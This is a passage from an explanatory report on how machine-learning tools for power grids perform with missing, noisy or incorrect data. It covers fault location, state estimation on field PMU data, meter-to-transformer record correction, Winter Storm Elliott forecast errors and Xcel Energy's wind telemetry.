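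In the same paper, the researchers also trained the models on data from fewer relays. With only the two relays on one line, the neural network's location error rose from 10.2% to 19.7%, while its classification score hardly changed. A conventional method using the two relays at the ends of the faulted line had an error of 2.7%. But the researchers gave it the line's exact length and electrical properties and told it which line had the fault, none of which the learned models received. Part of its advantage therefore came from perfect equipment records. The researchers did not corrupt those records or test the conventional method on noisy or clipped signals, so it remains unclear which approach would perform better on a grid with poor records.

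### Load forecasts with missing and noisy inputs

*FUSION* (2025), a paper about scheduling work on small servers close to their users, includes a test on a public electricity-load dataset. The load figures stood in for demand on the servers, but the forecasting problem is similar to a utility's. The researchers deleted 30% of the values at random, added noise, inserted sudden bursts, and then forecast the next ten time steps.

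The average squared error rose from 0.0126 to 0.0485 for a long short-term memory network, a common type of neural network for time series, and from 0.0134 to 0.0592 for a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The square root of this figure, which gives the typical error on the scale of the load, roughly doubled for both. A third, more compact network that the paper favours started with the highest error of the three, 0.0152, and ended with the lowest by a small margin, 0.0467.

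Because the researchers applied all three kinds of corruption together, nobody can tell from these figures which one caused the damage. Deleting values at random is also a mild test, because the model nearly always has a recent value to use. With 30% of values deleted, the chance that eight particular consecutive readings are all missing is about 1 in 15,000. An eight-hour communication failure, by contrast, removes every reading in that period.

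*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) uses a more careful design, with eight sensor-fault scenarios based on failures documented in studies of industrial data. It applies them to four real-world forecasting tasks on a common scale of severity, and reports a model's error on clean data, its error during the fault and its degradation separately. This is useful because a model's degradation can be small partly because it had a higher error on clean data, as with the compact network in *FUSION*. Such tests are still uncommon, and according to *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026), researchers rank forecasting models almost entirely by their accuracy under normal conditions.

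### Wrong maps and learned controllers

Some models take a map of the grid as an input alongside the meter readings. A graph neural network represents each bus as a node and each line as a link, and repeatedly updates every node with information from its neighbours. An error in the map can therefore corrupt the result even if every meter reading is correct.

Suppose one step of such a network estimates the voltage at an unmeasured bus by averaging the voltages of its neighbours. The bus is connected to a neighbour at 1.00, and the line to a second neighbour at 0.94 is open. With a correct map, the estimate is 1.00. If the map still shows the second line as closed, the estimate is 0.97. A trained network's calculation is more complicated, but it relies on the links in the same way.

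In *Graph Machine Learning*, Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026) reviewed 792 publications on graph machine learning for power systems. For state estimation, they name guaranteeing robustness to topology errors, bad data and distribution shift as the main open challenge. They also describe encouraging results with changing grids. On a standard 123-bus test circuit, one graph network located faults accurately despite noise and missing data, and handled unfamiliar topologies without retraining. But if researchers open a line and also update the model's map of the grid, they test only whether the model can handle a new situation. To test the effect of an outdated map, they would have to open the line without updating the map.

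Such a test could usefully compare a graph network with an ordinary neural network that receives no map. In one study that Sadric and colleagues discuss, simple networks were good enough for planning power flows when the topology stayed fixed, and graph networks did better when it varied. An ordinary network cannot receive a wrong map, although it will have learned the old topology from its training data. The comparison would show how many wrong records a map can contain before the graph network does worse than the ordinary one.

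Learned controllers raise a further problem, because their actions change the measurements they receive next. For example, a simple controller that must keep a voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 might lower it by 0.01 at each step while the reading is above 1.05. If the sensor freezes at 1.06, the controller keeps lowering the voltage. After 12 steps the real voltage is 0.94, below the permitted range, but the sensor still reads 1.06. A forecasting model with the same frozen sensor would make a bad forecast, but it would not change the voltage.

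Researchers cannot test a controller properly on recorded data, because the readings do not respond to what the controller does. They need a simulator in which sensors fail while the controller is acting. About 5% of recent publications in Sadric and colleagues' review use reinforcement learning, in which software learns to control something by trial and error. The reviewers judge that this work is still largely proof of concept, with small test grids and no standard evaluation method. There is too little evidence to give a general figure for how well learned grid controllers tolerate missing observations.

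### How few studies test for this

*A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025) covers 119 studies published between 2020 and 2024. Only 16.0% used any real-world data. The reviewers name five that examined robustness to noise and call missing data "largely unexplored". About a quarter of the studies assumed that a communication network would deliver the measurements, but few assessed its delays or reliability. Most of the near-perfect scores in this literature come from tests with complete, noise-free data that arrive instantly.

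Outsiders cannot easily run the missing tests, because 82.5% of the studies gave no access to their data and only 1.7% released code or models. More than half did not state how often the simulated sensors took a reading.

Some of the reviewers also ran the sensor-removal experiments described above, so they had an interest in finding a gap. However, the review of graph methods by Sadric and colleagues, a different team, also suggests a gap. They found that current benchmarks underrepresent imperfect sensing and that only a small fraction of publications share code, data or trained models.

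The experiments on faults also come from one research group and use one grid layout, so they do not confirm each other independently. *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) begins to address this with simulated data from four grids, from 20 to 345 kilovolts, and fixed rules for how much of the grid a model can observe. Models trained to detect faults on one grid transferred to another much better than models trained to locate faults.

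More measurements did not always help. In this benchmark, the narrow views contain only readings from the ends of the faulty line, so the selection itself reveals which line has the fault. A model given readings from the whole grid has to infer this. That may explain part of the result, and it is a reason not to conclude that a utility could manage with fewer sensors.

### How often data fail, and which data fail together

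Experiments like these can show which inputs matter for which task. A utility that wants to locate faults should protect its current measurements first, while one that only wants to detect them can manage with much less data. To estimate the harm over a year, a utility would have to multiply the damage from each kind of failure by how often that failure happens, and the experiments measure only the damage. Losing every current reading on a grid at once has a large effect in a simulation, but eight relays are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time unless they share a cause, such as a faulty software update.

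Removing one component at a time can also make equipment look less important than it is. In the random-forest experiment, losing any single relay had almost no effect, probably because the relay at the other end of the line made up for it. But losing the middle substation, which took out four relays together, did have an effect.

How often two relays fail together depends on their communication network. Suppose each of two links is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down together for less than an hour a year. If they run through the same router and that router causes all the outages, both are down together for about 88 hours a year. The experiments treat these two networks as identical, although a model that needs at least one of the links would be cut off for about 100 times as long on the second.

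Failures can also coincide with the events a model is supposed to detect. A storm that brings down a power line may take the communication cable with it. Oelhaf and colleagues note in their review that lost communication and overflowing buffers can leave recordings of real faults incomplete, and saturation happens because the fault current is so large. A model could have complete data 99.9% of the time and still lack them for most of the seconds during which faults occur. To check for this, a utility would have to compare its logs of sensor and link failures with its fault logs, using clocks accurate enough to show which came first.

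## Tests on real grid data and AI that fills gaps

Data from a working grid contain flaws that no researcher put there, such as duplicate channels, unnoticed calibration errors and names that do not match the network model. Tests on these data show whether a model can handle such flaws, which simulations rarely include. However, nobody knows the true state of a real grid, so researchers have to compare the model's output with an imperfect reference.

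### A neural state estimator on a US grid

Moshtagh and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the voltages at 1,493 buses of an unnamed US transmission grid. PMUs directly monitor about 133 of those buses, or 9%. The networks approximate the conditional mean, so they can also estimate voltages at the other 91%. As far as the team knows, nobody had systematically tested such an estimator on field PMU data before.

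The utility provided SCADA snapshots from 2:00 and 2:30 every afternoon for six months. Lines had gone in and out of service during that time, so the researchers grouped the snapshots by topology. They kept only those with the most common topology between mid-July and mid-August, which left about 70, far too few to train a large neural network. Like Mestav and colleagues, they therefore made 25,000 synthetic training cases by drawing random loads and solving the circuit equations. They drew each load from its own curve, fitted to its values in the snapshots, so the synthetic cases may not preserve the way real loads rise and fall together.

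The field test used one hour of real PMU data from 15 August, with one reading per second. The data needed a lot of work before a neural network could use them. The researchers removed missing, frozen and zero values, and used separate records to match each PMU channel to a bus or line in the grid model. They deleted duplicate readings from dual-purpose relays. They also measured every angle from the same reference bus as in training, and removed the false jumps that occur when an angle passes 180 degrees and restarts at −180.

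The real readings also sat at slightly different levels from the synthetic ones, partly because instrument transformers are never perfectly calibrated. The team therefore scaled each channel by its own recent values instead of its training values. They also used a statistical test to find readings outside the range expected from training, and replaced those readings with the channel's training average. This greatly reduced the voltage errors at five example buses. But the test checks each channel separately, so it does not compare neighbouring meters, which is how conventional state estimation can catch a plausible but wrong reading. Operators also cannot yet see which readings have been replaced, though the team plans to add this.

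The researchers compared a network that received only voltages with one that also received currents.

| Test | Angle error, voltages only | Angle error, voltages and currents | Voltage magnitude error, voltages and currents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic cases withheld from training | 0.042° | 0.041° | 0.202% |
| Field data, after training on the full range of loads | 1.274° | 0.851° | 0.396% |
| Field data, after training on loads that varied by 5% around one snapshot | 0.209° | 0.177° | 0.083% |

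The better network's angle error was 0.851 degrees on field data, about 21 times its error of 0.041 degrees on synthetic data. On a line with a reactance of 0.1, like those in the three-bus triangle, the field-data error at one end shifts the computed flow by about 15 megawatts, while the synthetic-data error shifts it by less than 1 megawatt. Errors at the two ends of a line can partly cancel, so the effect in practice may be smaller.

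The synthetic test was also a poor guide to which measurements matter. In that test, current readings hardly improved the angle estimates, but on field data they cut the error by a third. A utility that relied on the simulation might have decided to do without them.

Moshtagh and colleagues compare the angle errors with a threshold of 0.573 degrees. They derive it from a standard that allows PMUs a total error of 1%, so it reflects instrument accuracy rather than the accuracy contingency analysis needs. The better network missed this threshold after training on the full range of loads, which varied by about 5% to 35% depending on the bus, but met it easily after training on the narrow range.

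### Why the narrow result is weak evidence

The narrow training set consisted of hundreds of small random variations on the 2:30 snapshot from 15 August. To score the network at all buses, the team averaged its estimates between 2:25 and 2:30 that afternoon and compared them with the same snapshot, so the correct answers were close to the values it had trained on.

A program that ignored the PMUs and always returned the average training state might also have scored well, but the paper does not report that comparison. The scaling step is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Standard scaling subtracts a channel's average and divides by its spread. If both numbers come from the preceding minutes, scaling corrects a PMU that always reads slightly high, as intended. But it also removes any real change that lasted throughout those minutes, so the network receives inputs close to its training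 average whatever the grid is doing. The voltage error adds to the concern because it was lower on field data than on the withheld synthetic cases, which had perfect inputs but a wider range of loads.

The test with the full range of loads is more informative, although its roughly 70 snapshots also included the one from 2:30 on the test day. Both tests cover a single topology and five minutes of an ordinary summer afternoon, with no line failure or sudden loss of a power plant. Averaging the estimates over those five minutes removes the rapid changes that PMUs are designed to capture. The network takes about 0.2 milliseconds per estimate, fast enough for 30 readings a second, but the test does not show whether it can track a grid that is changing that fast.

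As a second check, the team compared the estimates with the PMU readings at buses that have PMUs. The network had received those same readings as input, so it could do well by learning to copy them. A more convincing test would withhold a few PMUs altogether and compare their readings with the estimated voltages at their buses. *Dynamic State Estimation from Sparse PMUs via Physics-Informed Graph Neural Operators* (2026) uses a similar idea in training, removing the data from one measured generator in half of the training examples so that the model learns to predict generators it cannot observe. But its tests used standard 39-bus and 118-bus systems, with data that contained no outliers.

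### Inferring missing loads in Switzerland

Jacquod and colleagues also used real measurements to test their method for filling in missing loads. Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, supplied readings from every substation for January and July 2015. The team inferred the five largest loads from the others with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights to stop the model from fitting noise.

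The typical error was about 25% of a load's normal variation, at least five times the error for the largest loads on the synthetic Swiss grid. The researchers attribute the difference to noise and far less training data. They also had to raise the penalty from 0.00001 to 10,000, which suggests that the synthetic loads followed fine patterns the real ones did not. Always guessing the average would give an error of 100% on this scale, so the regression still explained about 94% of the variance.

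Operators care more about the flows on lines, which had smaller errors. An error in an inferred load spreads over the lines that meet at its bus. The team estimated that a 20-megawatt error at a bus with four lines changes each flow by about 5 to 10 megawatts. Flows computed from the inferred loads rarely differed by more than 10% from those computed from the true loads, and the errors were no worse on heavily loaded lines. A 10% error can still hide an overload, since a line at 104% of its rating could appear to be at 94%. Because both sets of flows came from the same network model, the comparison could not reveal whether that model represented a line or switch incorrectly.

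The team picked training and test moments at random from the synthetic data. If it did the same with the Swiss readings, most test moments came shortly before or after one the model had trained on. Training on January and predicting July would have been a harder test, and closer to what happens when a utility uses a model trained on last season's data.

An operator who lost contact with a substation could train a regression in seconds to estimate its load, but would need to know which reading had failed and have an archive of correct past values for that load and all the others. The method hardly works for generators, but Jacquod and colleagues point out that large power plants often have backup communication links, so their data go missing less often. The regression can therefore make up for weak telemetry at the loads partly because telemetry at the plants is better.

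### Correcting phase and transformer records

Missing measurements are easy to notice, but a wrong entry in the equipment records can go unnoticed for years. Utilities have begun to use smart-meter data to look for these errors. Most American homes receive power from a small transformer on one of the three phases of a local line. The utility needs to know each home's phase to balance the three, and its transformer to tell whether that transformer is overloaded.

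Lee, Rehm and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Power-Band based Data Segmentation Method for Enhancing Meter Phase*, looked for errors in the records of 13 feeders (local distribution circuits) in North Carolina, using a year of 15-minute voltage and power readings from 3,961 meters. Their method relies on voltages rising and falling together at meters on the same phase, especially those on the same transformer.

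A customer's own consumption can mask this pattern. A house that draws 10 kilowatts at 240 volts through a 0.05-ohm wire lowers its own voltage by about 2 volts, enough to hide a shared change of half a volt. At 1 kilowatt the drop is only 0.2 volts. To identify phases, the researchers therefore used periods of low consumption and sorted the meters into groups with similar voltages. To identify transformers, they excluded periods of very low consumption, because when little current flows, homes on the same phase have almost the same voltage whichever transformer serves them.

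The method flagged 248 phase labels as wrong, and utility engineers confirmed 191 of them in the field. The paper reports an accuracy of 98.6%, but this figure assumes that every unflagged label was correct. This version of the method gave each group of meters the phase that most of them had in the records. A second version grouped the meters without using the recorded phases. With that version, engineers confirmed 215 errors, and then nine more in another round. The first version had therefore apparently missed at least 33 wrong labels, perhaps because it relied on the records it was checking.

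Matching meters to transformers was much harder. A first comparison of voltages flagged 123 meters, of which engineers confirmed 14 as wrongly assigned. Excluding periods of very low consumption cut the list to 19, of which 10 were confirmed, but it also removed four real errors, all on a feeder that the utility had rearranged several times. The method also cannot check a transformer that serves only one customer, because there is no second meter to compare.

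Field visits mattered because automatically changing every flagged record would also have introduced errors. For phase labels, the utility would have corrected 191 records and spoilt 57, a clear improvement. For the 19 flagged transformers, it would have corrected at most 10 records and spoilt nine, and for the longer list of 123, it would have corrected 14 and spoilt 109. The voltage comparison was no worse than many useful screening tests, but so few transformer records were wrong to begin with that false alarms on the longer list far outnumbered real errors.

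### Dense neighbourhoods and overloaded transformers

Voltage data are even less reliable for matching customers to transformers when the transformers stand close together. Li, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Imperfect Signals to Trustworthy Structure*, worked with Oncor, a large Texas utility, on three feeders with more than 8,000 meters. The voltages of some customers on different transformers had a correlation above 0.95. In one case, the voltages of one transformer's customers resembled those of the neighbouring transformer's customers more than they resembled each other, so a method based on voltage alone would have merged the two groups.

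The team therefore added location data by converting street addresses into coordinates. It flagged customers whose recorded transformer was more than three times as far away as the nearest one, and customers whose voltage did not match the rest of their group. For each flagged customer, the software grouped nearby customers by voltage and position, then chose the transformer that already served most of the customer's group. It also rejected assignments that would overload a transformer.

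Li and colleagues put the accuracy of Oncor's original records for these feeders at about 80%, and of the corrected ones at over 95%. They do not describe a field survey behind either figure, so the result is harder to assess than the North Carolina one. Their sensitivity test is also a reason for caution. In four example areas, the software chose the same transformers whether it considered two or three candidates, but with four candidates, its choice changed in three of the areas. In one of those three, it went back to the transformer in Oncor's original record, which the researchers had presented as an error.

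The overload check can hide real overloads, which matters for safety. One transformer with a limit of 8 kilowatts appeared to have a peak load of 11.3 kilowatts, so the software reassigned a customer to another transformer in the records. That is reasonable if the original record was wrong, but some transformers really are overloaded as customers buy electric cars and heat pumps. A program that treats overloads as impossible will reassign a customer in those cases too, and the utility will lose the evidence that the transformer needs replacing.

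The team gives each correction a confidence score, based on how much better the chosen transformer fits than the alternatives. In four examples, the new assignments scored between 0.511 and 0.689 and the original ones scored the rest of 1, so the closest case was almost a tie, at 0.511 to 0.489. A later version of the work, *Enabling Scalable Topology Inference in Distribution Systems via Constrained Multi-Source Inference* (Li, Mai and colleagues, 2026), recommends sending staff to check the low-scoring connections. It also warns against simply deleting poor data, because this can leave too little to work with in areas with few instruments. However, the score comes from the same voltages and coordinates as the assignment, so if a customer's address is wrong in the billing system, the software could choose the wrong transformer and give it a high score.

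Results from one kind of network may not carry over to another. *A data-driven approach for topology correction in low voltage distribution networks* (2025) tests a method for determining which feeder served each customer. In one network, the method's accuracy fell from 94.56% in a single-phase setting to 55.56% in a three-phase setting, where it also had to identify the phases.

### Rebuilding old records in New York

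Sometimes records are so poor that people must rebuild them before they can train a model. In 2004, Consolidated Edison began working with Columbia University to find out whether the utility's historical records could be used to predict equipment failures. One part of the project dealt with manholes, which can smoke, catch fire or explode when the insulation on low-voltage cables breaks down.

Rudin, Waltz and colleagues (2012), in *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid*, first had to work out which cables entered which manholes. The cable records came from the accounting department and the manhole locations from another source. When the team compared the two by manhole type, number and local area code, only about half of the cable records matched. They standardised the spelling and allowed for staff having entered the code of a neighbouring area. Where only one end of a cable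 had a clear match, they assigned the other end to the nearest plausible manhole, because these cables are short. These steps raised the matched share to about three-quarters, but around 5% of the matched cables were then too long to be real, so the team went back to look for mistakes.

The records of past events were notes that dispatchers had typed in a hurry. They had written "service box", a type of underground structure, in at least 38 ways. The researchers extracted the structure's name and the street address from each note, and kept the match only if the structure was within 200 metres of the address. They had planned to use the dispatchers' category codes, which were designed to separate serious events from minor ones. But the codes did not match the judgement of experts who read the notes, and the free text turned out to be more reliable.

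Some errors made the models look better than they were. Elsewhere in the project, a few models made perfect predictions because of confusion over time zones and over whether a date referred to an event or to its entry in the database. As a result, consequences of a failure seemed to come before it, and the models learned to recognise them. The cable records could have caused the same problem. Con Edison often installed extra neutral cables, which normally carry no current, after a serious event. The team had only a recent snapshot of the cables, so a manhole with many neutrals was often one where a serious event had already happened. The researchers therefore left the neutral cables out.

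Rudin and colleagues then ranked all 27,212 manholes in the Bronx by risk, without using any data from 2009, and compared the ranking with what happened that year. Of the 18 manholes that had a serious event, eight were in the top 10% of the list, compared with about two expected by chance. Eighteen events is a small sample, but many of the company's engineers had doubted before the project that anyone could predict such events. The researchers concluded that data cleaning mattered more than the choice of algorithm, and that any reasonable algorithm would do well on well-prepared data.

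*Reactive point processes* (2015) presents a later model of the New York manholes in which dates still matter. The effect of past events fades over time, so a wrong date can make an old problem look recent. According to Rudin, Passonneau and colleagues in *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City* (2014), Con Edison wanted the predictions to help it choose which manholes to inspect and repair, and where to install vented covers. Some of the records the researchers used dated from the 1880s.

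A current language model could probably read the dispatchers' notes in a fraction of the time, including all 38 spellings, but it could not recover information that nobody had kept. Con Edison's mapping system showed only the present layout of its cables, so the Columbia team began archiving copies in 2005 and could reconstruct earlier layouts only as far back as 2002.

### Whether AI removes the need for readiness

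Someone could argue from these projects that utilities should let AI fill the gaps instead of worrying about readiness. Installing PMUs at the remaining 1,360 buses of the US transmission grid would be expensive, while a trained network produces estimates for all of them at almost no cost. In North Carolina, engineers looking for wrong phase labels had to check 248 meters instead of 3,961.

Such savings are a good reason not to demand complete data before any use of AI. Matt Wakefield of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, says AI can support sound decisions with incomplete or inconsistent data, but only if utilities understand the limitations and design each use around them (*Why Data Readiness is One of Utilities' Most Urgent AI Challenges*, EPRI Journal, 2026).

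Infrastructure still matters even when AI can fill gaps, because each method filled one gap by relying on other data that were in good order. The neural estimator needed an accurate network model, an archive of SCADA snapshots and correct channel records. The Swiss regression needed working telemetry at most substations. The Oncor software checks which transformer already serves most of a customer's neighbours, so it works only where most of the records are right. A utility with poor data of every kind has the most gaps to fill, but it would lack the reliable data these methods need.

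Repaired data also need a check that does not depend on the data used for the repair. Field visits are the most reliable check, but others are cheaper. When a transformer fails, all its customers lose power at the same moment, so utilities can check voltage-based assignments of customers to transformers against outage logs. Li and colleagues list these logs as an optional source of evidence. Utilities could check a state estimator against measurements from a few PMUs withheld from the model, or from a portable meter at a bus that normally has none.

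The first North Carolina method missed some wrong phase labels, which suggests that checking only the records the software flags is not enough. A utility could also visit a random sample of the unflagged ones. If it checked 300 and found no errors, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rest were wrong. That might be good enough for balancing the load between phases, but a crew that needs to know whether a particular line is dead should test the line itself instead of relying on the records.

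The utility should also store an inferred value separately from the original record, with its source and date. Otherwise the next model will train on the inference as if someone had verified it in the field.

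## Forecasting and dispatch systems in daily use

A grid operator can measure the error in its demand forecast within a day, so forecasts in daily use produce years of measured errors. No such record exists for state estimators, because the exact state they try to compute is never known. Forecast errors are still hard to interpret because companies rarely change one thing at a time. A utility that installs better sensors often replaces its software in the same year, and the weather is different too.

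### Rooftop solar and net demand

Operators usually need to forecast net demand, the power the grid must deliver. It equals what customers use minus what their own solar panels produce, and grid meters record only this difference. According to an article from about 2013 on the news site Canary Media, utilities receive separate data from wind farms but none from customers' rooftop panels. At the time, the Midwest had so little solar power that its effect was lost in the normal forecast error, but the effect grows with every new panel.

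Suppose a city's customers use 1,000 megawatts at 1 p.m. on a summer day in any weather, and their solar panels produce 200 megawatts in full sun. A model trained on that summer learns that net demand is 800 megawatts on a clear day and 1,000 under heavy cloud. By the next summer, customers have 50 percent more panels, which produce 300 megawatts in full sun.

| Sky at 1 p.m. | Forecast from last summer's pattern (MW) | Actual net demand (MW) | Forecast error (MW) |
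|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 700 | 100 too high |
| Clouds halve solar output | 900 | 850 | 50 too high |
| Heavy cloud, no solar output | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |

After a sunny week of forecasts that were 100 megawatts too high, an operator might start subtracting 100 megawatts. On the first overcast day, the corrected forecast would be 100 megawatts too low, and too few power plants would be running.

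Two errors can also cancel. If new air conditioners add 100 megawatts of demand over the same year, net demand on a clear afternoon is 800 megawatts again and the forecast looks accurate. At 8 p.m. the panels produce nothing while the air conditioners are still on, so demand is 100 megawatts above the forecast.

Every meter in this example works, but the operator cannot see the change in the number of panels, which is a distribution shift, because nobody measures solar output separately. One remedy is to forecast consumption and solar output separately, then subtract the second from the first. An older Utility Dive brief describes how the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) worked on this for Xcel Energy, a utility serving eight states. NCAR made up for the missing rooftop data with satellites, sky cameras, pollution monitors and readings from publicly owned solar installations.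 Such an estimate of solar output still depends on knowing how many panels there are. If the utility's records leave out a fifth of them, the estimate will be a fifth too low.

### Winter Storm Elliott

Forecasts can also fail when the weather is unlike anything in the training data. Extreme cold spread across the eastern United States just before Christmas 2022. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) examined how eight balancing authorities had forecast their peak demand one to four days ahead. Many of them try to keep their error near or below 3%, but the average error was 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December. Most of the 64 forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error, and only eight were too high.

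Some companies ran "backcasts", in which they put the actual temperatures into their forecasting models, to find out whether wrong weather data had caused the errors. The results were still inaccurate, so wrong temperatures explain only part of the error. The rest came from how the models turned temperature into demand.

FERC and NERC give several reasons why the usual relationship did not hold. Heat pumps rely on electric resistance heating in severe cold, and a home's hourly demand at −23°C can be up to four times its demand at 0°C. The temperature also fell very fast, from 9°C to −14°C in Chattanooga. Heaters normally switch on and off at different times, so 100 heaters of 10 kilowatts each, running a third of the time, together draw about 330 kilowatts. If they all run constantly, they draw 1,000 kilowatts. Most companies had also expected the holiday weekend to lower demand.

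The models had few or no similar days to learn from. Most companies used three years of past demand, and for one of them, temperatures were three standard deviations below normal December lows. A longer record might have helped a little by including the January 2014 polar vortex, which hit the central and eastern states, but it would not have contained a Christmas weekend like this one. It is unclear from the inquiry's analysis which of the forecasts were machine-learned, but any model fitted to past demand would have had the same difficulty.

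Better data could have made up for some of the missing history. A utility that knows how many homes have heat pumps can estimate how much power they will draw at a temperature it has never experienced. FERC and NERC found that companies that better understood what drove their cold-weather demand made better forecasts, and that those treating an outside forecasting service as a "black box" did somewhat worse. FERC and NERC call combining smart-meter data with AI a promising way to learn what drives demand.

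Adding a margin for error by hand also made forecasts more accurate. Santee Cooper in South Carolina and the Kentucky utilities LG&E and KU did this and had the lowest forecast errors for 24 December, yet both still had to cut off customers during the storm. Plant failures explain the blackouts better than forecast errors do. At the worst moment, 90,500 megawatts of generating capacity was unexpectedly out of service, and FERC and NERC concluded that accurate demand forecasts alone could not have made up for the loss.

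On the supply side, wrong data were a bigger problem. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, relied on what plant owners had told it about their units. In many cases it did not learn that a unit could not run until it needed the power. Over three-quarters of the units that failed because of freezing did so at temperatures above their documented minimum. An AI system that scheduled plants from these records would have counted on the same units.

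Average errors can make such failures look unimportant. If a forecast is off by 2% on 29 days and by 11% on the thirtieth, the monthly average is 2.3%, which meets a 3% target. The consultant Alison Silverstein told S&P Global that forecasts should be judged by their misses rather than their average error.

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, explicitly plans for forecast errors. Its staff group past errors in wind forecasts, demand forecasts and plant outages by the weather in which they occurred. They use these groups to estimate how wrong the next seven days' forecasts could be, and start slow plants early if the possible shortfall is large. Before Winter Storm Elliott, SPP committed several gigawatts of mostly gas-fired generation in advance. It still needed much more gas-fired capacity than the quick-starting units it had committed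 early. A method based on past errors can underestimate an unprecedented storm, but unlike a single forecast, it gives operators a reason to keep plants in reserve.

### Wind-turbine telemetry at Xcel Energy

Xcel's wind forecasts improved after the company obtained much better telemetry. *Wind Energy Forecasting* (Parks, Wan and colleagues, 2011) describes how Xcel began gathering data from individual turbines in October 2008 and hired NCAR that December to build a forecasting system. NCAR delivered a complete version in October 2009. By the end of 2010, Xcel was collecting data more than once a minute from 1,929 turbines, which made up 80% of its wind capacity.

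Other companies owned most of the turbines, so Xcel had to negotiate with each one for the data. It asked for ten live measurements but typically received only some. The three most useful were a turbine's power output, the wind speed at the turbine and whether the turbine was available to run. Weather masts at the wind farms were less useful because many had broken or badly maintained sensors.

The forecasting system used physical models to predict the weather and a statistical program to correct and combine their forecasts. The program compared each model's past forecasts with the wind measured at each turbine over the previous 90 days. Formulas derived from turbine data then estimated electricity output from the corrected wind speed. The correction matters because the power in the wind rises with the cube of its speed, so a model that predicts 8 metres per second when the wind turns out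 to be 7 overstates the power by about 49%.

The table gives the average error of the day-ahead forecasts as a share of installed wind capacity.

| Xcel company | 2009 | 2010 | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Service Company of Colorado | 18% | 14.3% | 20% |
| Northern States Power | 15.65% | 12.2% | 22% |
| Southwestern Public Service | 16.4% | 14.0% | 15% |

Parks and colleagues write that the gains would have been impossible without the investment in turbine data. Their figures cannot confirm this, because Xcel changed its weather models at the same time, and better models could explain much of the improvement. In 2009 Xcel had used one public model, taken wind speeds from points near its wind farms, and converted them to power with the manufacturers' curves. Unusually low wind output in January and February 2010 also reduced the errors at two of the three companies.

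Xcel could have separated the effect of turbine-level data from that of the new weather forecasts by comparing wind farms. About 20% of its capacity had no turbine-level data but did get the new forecasts. If errors there had fallen as much as elsewhere, the turbine-level data would have added little. The published results combine all of each company's wind farms, so outsiders cannot make this comparison.

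A smaller test at one wind farm gives more direct support for the value of turbine data. Researchers compared four ways of estimating the farm's power output from wind data. A single power curve for the whole farm had an average error of 8.8% of capacity, and separate curves for different wind directions reduced it to 7.7%. A neural network using data from two weather masts reached 6.1%. A simple calculation had the lowest error, 4.0%, using the power curves for the farm's two types of turbine, the number of turbines running and an estimate of the farm's losses. The researchers suspected that poor input data had limited the neural network's accuracy. Because the two methods used different inputs, the test does not show which would be more accurate with the same data.

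NCAR's publicity reported a larger improvement. UCAR's *NCAR wind forecasts save millions of dollars for Xcel Energy* (2011) gives an improvement of 35% and savings of $6 million in 2010. The 35% does not match the technical report's reductions of 15% to 22%, though it may refer to a later version or a different comparison. The savings figure is more plausible, because Xcel had estimated that each percentage point of error cost over $1 million a year in Colorado alone, where the error fell by 3.7 points.

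The system had rules for bad or missing inputs. It flagged a turbine's data as bad if they were more than five minutes old, the wind speed was negative, or the output exceeded 120% of the turbine's rating. Around 90% of the data usually passed, although some outages lasted weeks. The conversion formula normally started from the turbine's latest output and wind speed. If the output was missing, the system estimated it from the measured wind and the manufacturer's curve. With no live data at all, it applied that curve to the forecast wind. When live data stopped, the program that combined the weather models kept using its last weights instead of adjusting them.

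Operators always received a forecast, which is useful but can hide how poor its inputs are. But their display also showed a band around the forecast, wide enough to cover 75% of the past seven days' errors, so after a calm week the band would be narrow even with a storm on the way. The 2010 system also could not predict ice on turbine blades, which caused some large errors. NCAR later extended its use of machine learning and added icing predictions, according to *A comprehensive wind power forecasting system* (2020).

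### Getting data from one system to another

Xcel had to connect machines from many manufacturers and owners to one forecasting system. This kind of integration can go wrong even if every sensor is accurate.

A common problem is that systems divide the same equipment differently. Xcel bought power by wind farm but forecast it by point of connection to the grid. Some farms had several connection points, and others shared one. Suppose a contract covers 100 megawatts of turbines, of which 60 connect at point A and 40 at point B. If a table assigns them all to A, the forecast for the company is still right, but the forecast for A is up to 40 megawatts too high and the one for B is too low by the same amount. A check on the company's total would not reveal the mistake, but a program that calculates line flows could warn of an overload near A that does not exist.

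Measurements also need to mean the same thing across turbines. Turbine makers used different codes for a turbine's condition, and Xcel translated all of them into "available" or "unavailable". A mistake in that translation could make the forecast include turbines that were under repair. Readings of the direction a turbine faced were unusable because two turbines facing the same way could show different angles unless someone had calibrated them to true north.

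An inaccurate clock causes errors in a plant's power readings only when its output is changing. Suppose a wind farm's output is rising by 10 megawatts a minute and its clock is three minutes slow. The reading stamped 12:00 was taken at 12:03, so it is 30 megawatts higher than the output at noon. If an operator adds it to readings from other plants to work out total demand, the total will be 30 megawatts too high. A slow clock can also make a model look more accurate in testing than it would be in use, because the archived data for noon contain information from three minutes later.

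Delay is easier to detect, as long as the time stamp shows when the sensor took the reading. If a communication server stamps an old value with the current time, a five-minute limit like Xcel's will not catch the delay. The right limit also depends on how the data are used. Five-minute-old data are good enough for a wind forecast that updates every 15 minutes, but not for choosing between batteries that can change their output almost instantly.

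Control centres commonly keep a backup server that takes over if the main one fails, a step called failover. The backup needs the same equipment names, recent data and model version as the main server. If staff renamed 20 turbines last month and updated only the main server, the forecast will omit those turbines at failover, when the operators are already dealing with another fault. A utility can find such mismatches in advance by running on the backup for a day.

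For security, utilities separate the networks that control equipment from their office networks, so that an attacker who gets into someone's email cannot open a breaker. Xcel placed a server between the wind farms and its corporate network to receive turbine data over encrypted connections. The forecast went to a file and an operator display rather than directly to the power plants. This limits the harm a bad forecast can do, but someone must notice when the display stops updating.

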